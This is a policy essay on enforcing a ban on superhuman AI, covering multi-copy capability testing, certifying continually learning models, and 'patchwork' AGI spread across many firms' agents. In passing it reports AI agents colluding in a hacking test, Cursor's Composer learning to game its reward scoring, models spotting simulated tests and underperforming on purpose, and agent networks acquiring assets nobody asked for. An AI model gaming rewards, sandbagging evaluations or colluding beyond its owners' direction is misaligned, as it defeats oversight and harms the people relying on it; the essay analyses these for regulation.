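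Single-agent tests could still have shown OpenAI that a break-in was possible, since individual agents made some of the key discoveries. But a test of hacking skill doesn't measure how readily copies cooperate. OpenAI thinks this tendency came partly from training its models to work in teams. The tendency is a property of the weights, but an inspector can see it only by running several copies where they can find each other.

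### What a collective test would measure

A collective test would run the same tasks with one copy, then ten, 100 and 1,000, and record how the score changes. The invented scores in the table show why one number isn't enough:

| Copies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 40 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 34 |

Testing one copy of each model wouldn't distinguish them. If a ban applied at a score of 70 and Model A kept gaining ten points for each tenfold increase in copies, 100,000 copies of it would reach that score, while Model B would probably never reach it.

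Inspectors would have to try different ways of organising the copies, since ten teams of ten and one team of 100 can get very different results. They should use the best result, as they would with scaffolds. They should also give a single long-running copy the same total compute, to find out whether any gain came from cooperation or only from using more compute. The tasks should include some with an automatic checker and some without. In a separate trial on a closed test network, inspectors should give the copies a way to communicate without telling them to use it, and record whether they start working together.

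The cost of testing rises in proportion to the number of copies. Running 1,000 copies for 12 hours, ten times on each of 12 tasks, would take 1.44 million copy-hours, or about $2.9 million if each copy needed a whole chip at $2 an hour. The same test with 100,000 copies would cost $288 million, so inspectors would have to estimate the results for very large groups from smaller ones.

Nobody can yet reliably predict how well a team of agents will perform. Wang and colleagues built a simple statistical model from the average and spread of scores for single agents and teams of ten. It correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but on one graphics-chip task it predicted a gain of about 1% and the teams gained 40%. Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation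 in performance.

### How many copies make up for a weaker model

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to measure how many copies of an old model it takes to match one copy of a newer one. Researchers could give 1,000 copies of a 2024 model and a single copy of a 2026 model the same difficult new tasks, tools and deadline. If the old copies never matched the newer one, however well the researchers organised them, extra copies would be a poor substitute for a better model, and testing one copy with a safety margin might be enough. If they matched it on most kinds of work, a law that required testing only one copy would miss much of what an operator could do.

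Wang and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison, using several teams of the much smaller Qwen model for the price of five runs of OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks. On the theorem, eight Qwen teams reached 52.0 and five Sol agents reached 47.9. This is good evidence that using more agents can sometimes make up for using a weaker model when a computer can score the answers. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on work with no automatic scorer, where the case for collectives is weakest.

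They would also need much larger groups. The biggest team in Wang and colleagues' study had 100 members, and the Hugging Face board had about 1,200. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be 250,000 times the size of that board. Until researchers can predict results at such scales, a regulator could limit each operator to the largest number of cooperating copies that inspectors have tested.

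## Whether a continually learning system can be certified

Limiting an operator to the number of copies that inspectors have tested assumes that the copies don't change after the test. But developers want AI agents to get better at a job by doing it, as people do, which researchers call continual learning. If an agent passes its test in January and learns on the job until July, its certificate no longer describes the agent in use.

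### How a product changes after its test

The most direct way for an AI to keep learning is to keep changing its weights. A developer could continue training the model on customers' corrections after release. If each customer's copy learned separately, a provider with three million customers would soon be running three million different models, each with its own fingerprint.

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed. The scaffold saves notes, or short programs called skills, and puts the relevant ones into the model's context when a similar task comes up. Suppose an agent spends 40 minutes working out how to export invoices from an old accounting program, then saves the script that worked, so the next export takes a minute. An inspector who tests only the weights will get the same result as before, no matter how many scripts the agent has saved.

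The developer can instead train a new version privately and swap it for the old one. Each version stays fixed while customers use it, so an inspector could test any of them but might not keep up with new releases. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, points out that behaviour can drift between releases even when overall capability improves. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about how the next will behave.

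### Whether leading systems already learn in use

Public evidence suggests that the leading chatbots and agents don't change their weights while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay written after the Hugging Face attack, describes today's continual learning as consisting entirely of text files that the scaffold feeds to the agent. It adds that this often works badly. For example, Claude tends to bring up a user's job search from its memory when answering a question about fruit flies.

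The closest exception is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains it on what users do. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into scores, and adjusts all the model's weights to favour higher-scoring behaviour. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. Every user gets the same weights until the next release, so Cursor is replacing the model very quickly and the individual copies don't learn.

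In Cursor's own trials on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The training also taught the model two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool request, so the model learned to send one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor found the second behavior by monitoring live use, and changed the scoring to stop both.

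Composer is arguably close to a frontier system. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, version 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. That version was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor was modifying another developer's weights.

### Why models forget

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store everything a model knows, so changing them to add a new fact can damage older knowledge.

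O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how much small Qwen3 models retain by teaching them twenty invented facts in sequence. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, a model trained on a single repeated sentence per fact answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. A model trained on 24 varied examples of each fact answered 46% correctly.

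How well a model remembered a fact depended mostly on how researchers taught it later facts. After learning ten later facts from repeated sentences, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the earlier fact, compared with 44% to 48% after learning them from varied examples. This complicates certification, because what a model can still do in July depends on training data that didn't exist when an inspector tested it in January.

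O'Neill and colleagues also found that forgotten facts left traces. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact. Training had raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating that fact, and the model typically kept 69% of that increase. Inspectors should therefore be careful about treating a failed answer as proof that a dangerous ability is gone.

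There are partial remedies for forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the numbers that determine how readily a model produces words missing from its new training data. A one-line change to the training software removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable. In *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), mixing old training material with the new raised what a model retained of its first task, after five later updates, from 19.3% to 84.8%. But in the paper's larger models each new task became harder to learn, and one model's score on newly taught material fell from 0.76 to 0.38 over six tasks.

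All of these models were far smaller than the leading ones. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from deployment, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow.

### Test-time training and nested learning

In test-time training, part of the model adjusts its own weights to fit the text it is reading. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that what the model learns this way disappears when the text leaves its context. For an inspector, test-time training is therefore more like a long context than a lasting change to the model.

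The same Google researchers propose nested learning, in which parts of a model learn at different speeds. Fast parts update often to adapt to the current text, while slow parts change rarely and hold lasting knowledge. If a fast part overwrites something, a slower part may still hold it and can pass it back.

An experimental model design called Hope learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained from the lessons. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, almost matched what the ordinary model achieved when it learned each language separately. The largest models in these continual-learning tests had about eight billion weights, so these results don't establish whether the design would work at the frontier.

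Behrouz and colleagues write that in continual learning "there is no test-time or training-time". If so, there is no longer a point between training and use, when an inspector would normally step in. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results don't solve forgetting. He also said people trust today's AI partly because its weights are static, and warned that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users.

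Anthropic's researchers have been more optimistic. According to Transformer, Amodei suggested in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Published results fall well short of a satisfying solution, although companies may have better methods they haven't disclosed.

Developers may not need to solve continual learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the view that a model with a long enough context could keep six months of work experience there. Its weights would not change, so an inspector who checked only their fingerprint would see nothing new.

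### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators already deal with products that change after approval. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA's website now lists an August 2025 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

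A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as Ballard Spahr explains.

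Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on scans from new hospitals. Each version would have to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of 5,000 scans, without raising more false alarms than the previous version. If a version failed, hospitals would keep the previous one.

This works because the software does one task and the company can measure how well it does it. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a ban is partly meant to catch abilities that nobody planned. A device that reaches the minimum score in a medical plan has shown that it is good enough, but a model can stay under the maximum score in a ban because it is weak, because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because it underperformed on purpose.

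### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk systems, which must pass a check against the Act's requirements, called a conformity assessment, before sale. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider set out the changes in advance and documented them. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that might require reassessment.

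CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report that drew on input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies these rules to a retailer's recruitment software. The retailer might periodically retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. The vendor might also replace its general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether either change counts as substantial depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it, so a provider has a reason to define the expected changes broadly. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

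CERRE also describes a hospital where one program estimates a patient's surgical risk and passes the score to others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. The first program's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The recalibration probably isn't a substantial modification, but the program that watches for complications may now do worse, although nobody has changed it. A ban would face the same problem with a group of agents that learn from each other's output.

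These rules don't transfer easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) say they know of no technique that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. They suggest comparing the changed model with the original, using either scores across many abilities or answers to individual questions. A less demanding method is to estimate the change from the computing power or data that went into it.

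### Sixty-seven small updates

The Commission already uses computing power this way in its one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose an agent company takes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and updates its weights every day, each time using 0.5% of that amount, or 1.5 × 10^23 operations. About 1,700 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could do one update in a day.

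Each daily update uses 0.5% of the computing power of the original training, far below the one-third threshold. But after 66 days the updates add up to 33%, and the 67th takes the total to 33.5%, just over the threshold. A company that began on 1 January would cross it on 8 March. By the end of the year, the updates would have used 1.8 times as much computing power as the original training.

The result depends on how the regulator counts:

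| Counting rule | When the company first has a new model | New models in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each update separately | Never | 0 |
| Add updates, compare with the original training, and restart after each new model | Day 67 | 5 |
| The same, but compare with the latest new model's total | Day 67, then days 157 and 277 | 3 |

Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the test as applying to the computing power used for "the modification", in the singular, and the European Commission's FAQ uses similar wording. A company could argue that each daily update is a separate modification. A regulator could reply that a company's programme of updates is a single modification. The regulator's reading seems better, because otherwise any company could avoid the test by working in small steps. The test covers only companies other than the original developer, so the question wouldn't arise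 if the original developer made the updates.

At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, updates of the same size would cross the threshold in 14 days. Adding up the updates closes an obvious loophole, but the sum is a poor measure of what has changed. The model on day 67 is almost identical to the model on day 66, and in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, twenty tiny updates erased nearly everything the model had learned from the earlier ones. A ban should therefore treat the sum as a reason to test the model again, not as proof that it is new or dangerous.

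### Four ways to write the rule

A regulator could approve the update process, retest the product at intervals, limit how much it may change, or ban learning after release.

| Option | Weights that change in use | Growing memory | Frequent new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the process | Only if each update has to pass tests first | Possible if the plan limits what the agent may save | The best fit |
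| Retest at intervals | Inspectors must sample many different copies | Works if inspectors copy the memory too | Misses versions between tests |
| Cap the change | Easy to measure, but a poor guide to behaviour | A storage limit is easy to check, but one script can matter more than a thousand notes | Needs a fixed version to compare with |
| Forbid learning | A fingerprint check would catch it | Needs a separate rule on wiping memory | Each version needs its own approval |

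The FDA approves the process, and Cursor's experience shows the possible limits of that approach. The company followed a fixed cycle and ran tests before each release, but its model still learned to game the scoring in live use. An approved process would need monitoring after release as well as tests before it. It would also need a ceiling on capability, which the American state laws lack.

Retesting is simpler to explain but slow. If an inspection took a week, Cursor could have replaced the model 33 times before the inspectors finished. Daily testing would be expensive for a small company. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $30,000 each on average, so one run a day would cost about $11 million a year. Models may also behave differently under test. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model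 can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries tricks in the simulation. Inspectors could reduce this problem by testing copies of agents from real work with their memories intact.

Certifiers should compare each new version with the one they certified, not with the one before it. Suppose a test can detect only differences of two points or more, and each update adds 0.2 points. Each version would look the same as its predecessor, but after 50 updates the model would have gained ten points.

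A limit on how much a system may change works only if it measures the right thing. Liu and colleagues propose the strictest limit on weight changes so far. Many published models store each weight in four bits, rounded to one of 16 levels. Their method changes each weight by too little to alter the rounded value, so rounding the updated model gives back the released file exactly. They developed it to avoid "loss of certification", which they consider the main drawback of continual learning in deployment, since any ordinary update produces a file that the old test reports don't describe.

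The method lets an operator undo everything the model has learned since certification, which would be very useful to a regulator. But Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old tests still apply to the updated model, and their results show that its behaviour can change greatly even when its weights are within the permitted limits. In one failed run, they forced every weight back inside its permitted range, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still about two million, compared with 11 to 29 for the released model.

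The easiest rule to enforce for weights would be a ban on learning after release. Developers could still release improved versions, but each would need a full test first. This would change little for most leading developers at present, since they don't seem to update weights in use, but it would end Cursor's five-hour update cycle and slow urgent fixes. It would not stop agents from learning through memory unless the law also required operators to wipe it, and an office agent that forgot everything each month would be much less useful. A milder rule could let agents keep their memories but require a new test once the memories outgrew the size inspectors had tested.

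I think the safest starting point for a ban is to require frozen weights and tested memories, because inspectors can copy and examine both. A regulator could later allow faster updates if developers showed they could predict their effects.

### What would settle it

Researchers could test this with open models by taking several of different sizes, writing a change plan for each, and running a year's worth of daily updates on realistic data. After every update they would test for the abilities a ban covers, such as hacking or designing weapons, and record the biggest jump between consecutive tests. If the jumps were small and computing power or the type of data predicted them well, the regulator could reasonably approve a process with a cap. If a model sometimes gained a dangerous ability overnight from an ordinary update, the regulator would have to test every version before release.

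Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a smaller study of this kind, to see which measures of a modification predict a change in behaviour. A ban would also need a similar study of memory. Researchers could run two copies of an agent with the same frozen weights for six months, let only one save notes and skills, and then give both the same new tasks. The difference in their scores would show how much an inspector misses by testing the agent on its first day.

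The process also needs testing. A regulator could secretly add data to one of a developer's updates to teach the model a harmless but forbidden skill, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and see whether the developer's checks caught it before release. A developer whose checks kept missing such skills would lose its permission to update without inspection.

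## Who answers when capability is spread across many owners

The draft aggregation clause counts copies together when one person directs them. If the agents belong to several hundred firms that buy services from one another, nobody directs them all. An inspector could then test every firm's agent, find each one lawful, and miss a superhuman ability that exists only when the agents trade.

### The patchwork hypothesis

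*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that can together do any task people routinely do, though none of them can alone.

The argument that capability could be spread across many owners starts from the unevenness of today's AI. A model may answer doctoral-level science questions and then fail at a trivial task. A scaffold built for one kind of work can make an agent worse at others, so the agents on sale have different strengths. Price also encourages specialization, because a leading model costs too much for most jobs and businesses buy a cheaper specialist instead. Once agents can find and pay each other, an agent that lacks a skill can hire one that has it.

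In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first plans the work and hires a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth runs code to find trends, and the first writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could form gradually, or suddenly if somebody released much better software for assigning tasks. It might not need a central planner, and it could include people. If the agents chose the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

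Part of the premise is out of date. The paper notes that most models could not handle software tasks longer than about three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. The more one agent can do alone, the less it gains from hiring others, so superhuman ability may well appear first inside a single company. The point about price still holds, because even a very capable agent would save money by sending routine work to cheaper ones.

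### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes Comprehensive AI Services, a world of specialised AI services in place of one superintelligent agent. Research and development is a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. This would give them a growing stock of services, including services that create new ones. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". An agent with its own goals is then one product that people may choose to build, but progress doesn't depend on it.

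In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) explains that a service in this framework produces a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A service may still be superhuman at its one task. A ban on AI that outperforms people in most fields would therefore not apply to any single service, however capable the services were together.

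Drexler called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he partly recommends the spread of ability that worries Tomašev and colleagues. The two accounts differ mainly in the limits on each component. An agent in an open market might save money and pursue a plan for a year, which a service that stops when its job is done can't do. A legislator who preferred Drexler's version could require every hired agent to have a fixed budget and an end date. An inspector could check those limits more easily than general ability.

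*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also lists factors that make failure more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack. Miscoordination and conflict can do a lot of damage, but they make a group less capable, so a superintelligence ban mostly concerns collusion and emergent agency.

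### Agents that hire other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies work for each other. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. A company publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists what its agent can do, how to reach it and how callers must prove their identity. Another company's agent reads the card and sends a request. The receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task, which it can pause to ask for more information. It then returns a document or data. The requesting agent sees that result but not the receiving agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

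In advertising, for example, a publisher's agent could list "answering a deal proposal" as a skill, and an advertising agency's agent could find that listing and start negotiating.

More than 150 organisations back the standard, and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it directly, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that an add-on for payments between agents had more than 60 supporters by April 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which has hosted A2A since August, announced in October that it had 305 members. These figures count supporters and are weak evidence of how much work agents pass between companies. Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the standard.

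A2A has no central operator. An agent can fetch an agent card directly from another company's website, and the specification doesn't define a standard interface for registries. A regulator would have nobody to ask for a complete list of which agents delegate tasks to which others.

### Training runs without an owner

Strangers can also train a model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large company spreading one training run over several of its own data centres. The company is a single owner that a regulator can find, whereas a run over the internet may have hundreds of contributors.

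At least 70 contributors helped train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Each contributor trained a full copy of the model for about 20 minutes at a time, compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. Software called a validator scored the uploads and chose up to 20 to combine into the next version. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

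In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) went further and divided the model itself. Their company, Pluralis, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer graphics cards. The software split the network into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, so no participant ever held all the weights. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. A related proposal, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), aims to let a group train and run a model without the complete weights ever existing in one place.

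People can already run a model this way, but slowly. Users of BigScience's *Petals* each load part of a model and serve it to the others, and a model with 70 billion weights produces up to six tokens a second.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. That gives about 5 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B and 3 × 10^22 for the Pluralis model:

| Legal line | Operations | Covenant-72B | Pluralis model |
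|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, approval needed | 10^22 | Over | Over |
| EU, presumed general-purpose | 10^23 | Over | Under |
| MIRI treaty, forbidden | 10^24 | Under | Under |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | Under | Under |
| US state laws | 10^26 | Under | Under |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional ones. Their computing power had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade, because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

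Training runs conducted over the internet are much closer to fixed legal compute thresholds than to the frontier. If 20-fold annual growth continued from Covenant-72B, such a run would reach 10^25 operations in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. Neither 2026 run shows that growth yet, since both are at or below the range Epoch AI gave for 2025.

Both runs also had somebody a regulator could order to stop. Covenant-72B depended on its validator. Pluralis used a single program, the Authorizer, to admit machines, and hosted the service that saved the model's progress. But Avraham and colleagues write that the contributors' software is enough to train a model, and that services like the gatekeepers' make coordination and trust easier. Stopping a gatekeeper might also come too late. Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model, and anyone with enough chips could continue training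 from one.

### Five firms and a power company

Suppose a law bans any AI that outperforms leading human experts in most of five fields, and five firms each sell one agent. The table gives invented scores, where 100 is the level of a leading expert.

| | Software | Engineering | Law | Finance | Negotiation | Fields above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 130 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 1 |
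| Engineering consultancy | 70 | 125 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 1 |
| Legal service | 55 | 40 | 120 | 85 | 90 | 1 |
| Investment adviser | 85 | 45 | 75 | 115 | 70 | 1 |
| Sales agency | 60 | 35 | 80 | 70 | 108 | 1 |
| All five, no loss in trade | 130 | 125 | 120 | 115 | 108 | 5 |
| All five, 10% lost | 117 | 113 | 108 | 104 | 97 | 4 |
| All five, 20% lost | 104 | 100 | 96 | 92 | 86 | 1 |

Each agent is well within the legal limit. The group exceeds it if trade between the agents loses less than a sixth of the specialists' performance through vague instructions, misread results or the wrong choice of agent. If a new version of the protocol cut that loss from 20% to 10%, the group would go from being superhuman in one field to being superhuman in four, without any firm changing its weights, scaffold or budget.

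Suppose an investor asks the adviser's agent to gain control of a regional power company. The agent hires the consultancy's agent to assess the plants, the software agent to model demand, the legal agent to draft the offer and the sales agent to win over shareholders. Each job looks ordinary to the firm that does it. The investor set the goal, so a court could trace the work back to the investor and apply the aggregation clause.

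The case is harder without an investor. The adviser's agent has a standing instruction to find profitable assets, and the other four agents have instructions to sell their services and invest the fees. After a year of trading, the five agents together hold a controlling stake that no owner asked for. Each owner directed only its own agent, so the clause would treat the agents as five small systems.

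### Safeguards built into the market

Tomašev and colleagues propose to regulate the market as well as the agents. Their plan has four layers: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and external law and insurance.

The market would connect to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure only through controlled gates. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity tied to a verified legal owner. Agents would deposit money before taking on risky jobs and lose it if they misbehaved. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading after a sudden surge. Firewalls would prevent an agent that runs code from directly calling one that holds data.

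The plan also borrows from environmental economics, where a pollution tax makes a factory pay for the harm it does to others. Agents could pay for similar harm. If an agent filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant, it would pay a high fee for each entry because everyone else's searches would get slower and less accurate.

These measures would restore friction to trade. In the five-firm example, a regulator who could raise the loss from 10% to 20% would bring the group back below the threshold without shutting down any firm. But most friction adds cost and delay, and might not change the quality of the work.

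Monitors would look for groups of agents that trade heavily with each other over long periods, and for sudden increases in a group's ability to solve problems. They would keep their thresholds secret, since agents could learn to stay just below published ones.

All this assumes that somebody runs the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people design from ones that arise spontaneously, and sealed ones from open ones. It observes that in an open, spontaneous economy, AI agents would in effect take part in the ordinary human one. A2A is moving toward such an economy, and it has no operator who could install a circuit breaker. A safer market would also have to compete with looser ones that spend less money and time on checks. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge more, but they also warn that powerful interests, or a patchwork AGI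 itself, could capture the central machinery.

### Possible duty-holders

Each of the parties to such a network sees only some of it:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Use of models it hosts | Its customers' access | Open weights, and groups that mix several developers' models |
| Protocol maintainer | The standard, not the traffic | Nothing directly, though it can require signed identities in new versions | Firms can keep using an old version |
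| Registry or marketplace | Listings and perhaps hirings | Listings | Agents can find each other directly |
| Cloud provider | Customers and computing power | The machines | It may not know what the agents are doing, and some run elsewhere |
| Payment company | Who pays whom | Payments | Free exchanges leave no trace |
| Each participant | Its own agent's jobs | Its own agent | It doesn't know what the others do |

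A developer whose model powers the legal agent has no way of knowing about the engineering agent if that agent runs on a competitor's model. This is a problem with holding model developers liable, though they are the most tempting choice because there are few of them and state laws already cover the largest. Protocol maintainers are a poor choice, because holding them liable would be like holding the designers of email liable for a conspiracy that used it.

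Cloud and payment companies together could see much of the pattern. They already check customers' identities for other reasons, and a regulator could require them to report clusters of agents that buy heavily from each other. The regulator would then have to combine the reports, since no single company has them all. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes the gap between verifying each agent's safety and assuring the safety of the whole system. Closing that gap is a job for government, because no participant has the information or much reason to collect it.

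### Pollution and cartels

Pollution law shows how to divide responsibility when many parties contribute to one harm. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a contaminated site, and the firms that arranged to dump waste there, must pay to clean it up even if they weren't negligent. Courts can make one firm pay the whole bill unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, and that firm can then sue the others for their shares.

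This would spare a regulator from proving which of the five agents made the group dangerous, but it fits poorly in other ways. Every barrel of waste does some harm by itself, and the firm that dumps it knows what is inside. The legal agent's contracts, however, are harmless individually, and its owner may never hear of the power company. If one such contract could make a small firm liable for everything the network did, few small firms would trade. Shared liability is better suited to compensating people after a disaster than to enforcing a ban meant to prevent one.

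Corporate law is another model, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that it makes the firm liable for what its staff do together. But someone has to register a firm, and if five agents gradually form a partnership, there is no legal person to sue unless the law creates one.

Competition law deals with firms that act together without a contract. The EU forbids "concerted practices", which its Court of Justice defined in 1972 as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with cooperation. Two later cases are especially relevant to networks. In 2015 the court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels but sold none of their products. In 2016 it considered Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system, Eturas, whose administrator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court said that national judges could presume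 an agency took part if it knew of the message and didn't distance itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it to the authorities.

This analogy, too, is weakest on the question of what the owners knew. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. The algorithms' owners might not have known this was happening.

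A ban could supply the missing knowledge by requiring the regulator to notify owners. When the regulator found a group whose joint performance crossed the line, it would write to each owner it could identify, and to the cloud and payment companies involved. The owners would have a few days to stop trading within the group or show that the finding was wrong. Continuing after that would be the offence, just as staying silent after the message was the offence in the Lithuanian case. In the five-firm example with a 10% loss, withdrawing any two of the four superhuman specialists would be enough, as long as the other firms couldn't hire replacements. The regulator would need to know who owns each agent, so identity rules would have to come first.

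### Whether a network would act as one agent

Sceptics can argue that five firms trading services are just an economy. A human investor could hire five human firms and buy the same power company, and nobody would call the result a superintelligence. A few agents that each do one thing well may also fall far short of Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, so it would have no plan to overthrow a government.

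The evidence on teams gives the sceptics some support. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents often did worse than one agent with the same budget, even though their members shared a goal. Agents with different owners also have to bargain and protect secrets, and they can't see each other's reasoning. The loss in trade could easily exceed a sixth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate without instructions, but they all belonged to OpenAI and were working on the same test.

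The sceptics' argument is strongest against treating the network as a criminal or a conspirator. It is a weaker argument against regulating the network, since the pricing algorithms raised prices without any joint plan. A ban defined by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity probably applies only to something that can hold and pursue a goal. Defining the ban by performance across fields would remove that requirement, so it might cover a harmless market.

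Researchers could measure the loss in trade directly. They could take agents from several developers, give each a separate owner, a budget and a profit motive, and set them jobs that none can do alone. They could then compare the network with the best single agent given the same total budget. If the network won across many kinds of work, even when nobody was appointed to plan, then tests of each firm's agent would miss a real ability. For live markets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest similarly measuring how often groups solve tasks that no member can, and how broad the range of those tasks is.

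A different experiment would test for agency by removing one member halfway through a job, or by withdrawing the customer's money. If the work stopped when the money was withdrawn, the customer was in charge and the law could hold that person responsible. If the remaining agents found a replacement, raised new funds and carried on towards the same result, the network would be pursuing something that no owner had asked for. Regulators would then need the power to act against the group as a whole, even if its member firms changed.
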